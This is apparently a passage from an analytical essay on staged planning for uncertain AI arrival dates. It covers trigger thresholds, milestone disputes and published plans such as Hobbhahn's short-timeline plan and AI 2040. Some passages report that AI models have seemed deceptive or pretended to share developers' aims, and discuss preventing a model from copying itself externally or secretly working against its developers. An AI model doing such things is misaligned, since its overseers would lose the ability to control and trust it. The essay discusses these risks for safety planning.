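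Systems of triggers also take time to set up. In 2024 Karnofsky thought companies would need a year or two of experiments before formal standards and outside audits became common, with regulation possible after roughly two years. He warned that if-then commitments might not be good enough to contain dangerous capabilities that arrived within a few years. He also thinks such commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. A regular review is more useful than a trigger for gradual harm.

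Each switch between plans involves some loss. If the probability of early arrival hovers around 40%, a government with a single threshold could assemble and disband the emergency team several times. It can avoid this by setting a higher threshold for starting the team than for disbanding it. Suppose each switch means a loss of half a unit. Starting the team is then worthwhile only above 45%, and disbanding it only below 35%. After the milestone, both forecasts would still justify starting the team, but the original forecast would be only two points above the threshold.

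Repeated alarms can badly damage long-range work. If there is a 20% chance each year that a frightening new AI system leads officials to cut the university programme, the programme has only a 17% chance of lasting eight years. If the yearly chance of a cut is 5%, the programme has a 66% chance of lasting that long.

Even a genuine alarm doesn't make the programme worthless. The programme would be complete in January 2035, and on the original forecast AI has a 46% chance of arriving after that. If AI reaches the milestone, the chance falls to 23%. A programme that would be worth five times its remaining cost if completed before AI arrives is still a good investment at 23%. The government should therefore protect a minimum budget for long-range work and pay for the emergency team from another source.

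People may also dispute whether AI has reached a milestone, as they could have with METR's three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the panel gives the wrong verdict one time in five. If it announces that AI has reached the milestone, the chance of early arrival rises to only 38% on the original forecast, just too low to start the team, but to 49% on the corrected forecast, which is high enough. The decision then depends again on whether the forecast was biased, which a good milestone would prevent. For the trigger to work with the original forecast, the panel has to be wrong less than about 16% of the time.

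The post *Retroactive if-then commitments* suggests that the world has already ignored some reasonable triggers for pausing AI development. It describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause if systems seemed deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that AI models have since done all these things, or come close, and that companies should therefore pause now.

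This argument benefits from hindsight, since anyone inventing a 2020 commitment today knows what happened afterward. People in 2020 might have set the trigger at more serious deception than researchers have seen so far. But the argument does show that a trigger can be met without anyone acting if nobody wrote it down. People would also argue about what counts as "nearly". A planner should write down the test, the pass mark and who will judge it before anyone knows the result, and say what happens if the judge can't decide. One sensible rule is to respond to an unclear result by taking the easy preparatory steps and running another test within a few months.

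A commitment may also include conditions under which the company can stop complying. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could allow this if a competitor that hasn't made them is close to building a more capable model. This protects careful companies from falling behind, but it is another reason for a planner not to depend on a company's promise.

### Plans people have published

Most published AI plans cover only part of a staged plan. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asks what a company should do if it expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. He calls the post a low-effort attempt and hopes the companies have much better plans.

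Hobbhahn sets two minimum goals. The company must prevent its most capable model from being stolen or copying itself to outside computers. It must also make sure that the first AI to speed up safety research greatly, perhaps tenfold, isn't successfully working against its developers in secret. The company could then use that AI to make the next system safe. He assumes no scientific breakthroughs in safety and no major international treaties before then. These assumptions are prudent for a two-year plan, because treaties and new research fields take longer to develop. They would be far too pessimistic for a plan that assumes arrival in 2036, and a planner who kept them would neglect the slow work that could help most.

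Hobbhahn also gives a year-by-year timeline that could supply milestones. He expected AI to do eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks reliably in 2026 and to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. But the 2026 milestone is hard to judge without a definition of "reliably". METR's time horizon and OpenAI's internal research tasks suggest very different levels of current AI ability, and neither matches his wording exactly, so his supporters and critics could each cite the measure that favors their view.

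Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* also plans for early arrival. It describes a hypothetical leading AI company that expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years. Plans like this are useful for the first row of the planner's table, and more useful if she already knows what evidence would make her stop following them.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead proposes delaying the arrival of superintelligence. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country starts by declaring its computing infrastructure, the world temporarily stops training new models, and a long negotiation follows. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control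 deal, which would give both countries the time they need to make their systems safe without fear that the other will race ahead.

The scenario's authors prefer this to a permanent pause, which they call Plan S. They think it would probably collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment, and that secret projects would become more dangerous the longer it lasted. In *Executive summary*, a blogger is enthusiastic about the plan but wishes it said more about what happens if AI progresses more slowly than the authors expect. A staged plan would cover that case by setting out what to do if a milestone is missed.

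Plan A also depends on who is in office. One reader of the announcement objects that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence, and thinks the government might take over the AI companies instead. If the reader is right on either point, the people expected to act on the trigger may be unwilling to, or may prefer a different action. A government planner can't remove this risk, but she can choose early actions that would help under several political outcomes.

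The most urgent part of Plan A may be the technology for checking that both countries are keeping the deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that this technology would take one to two years to have ready. In our example, if governments started this work only after AI reached the milestone at the end of 2027, there would be a 16% to 47% chance that AI arrived before the technology was ready. If they started in January 2027, the chance would be at most 16%, even if AI later reached the milestone. Governments can begin this research before they agree on a treaty or a date for AGI.
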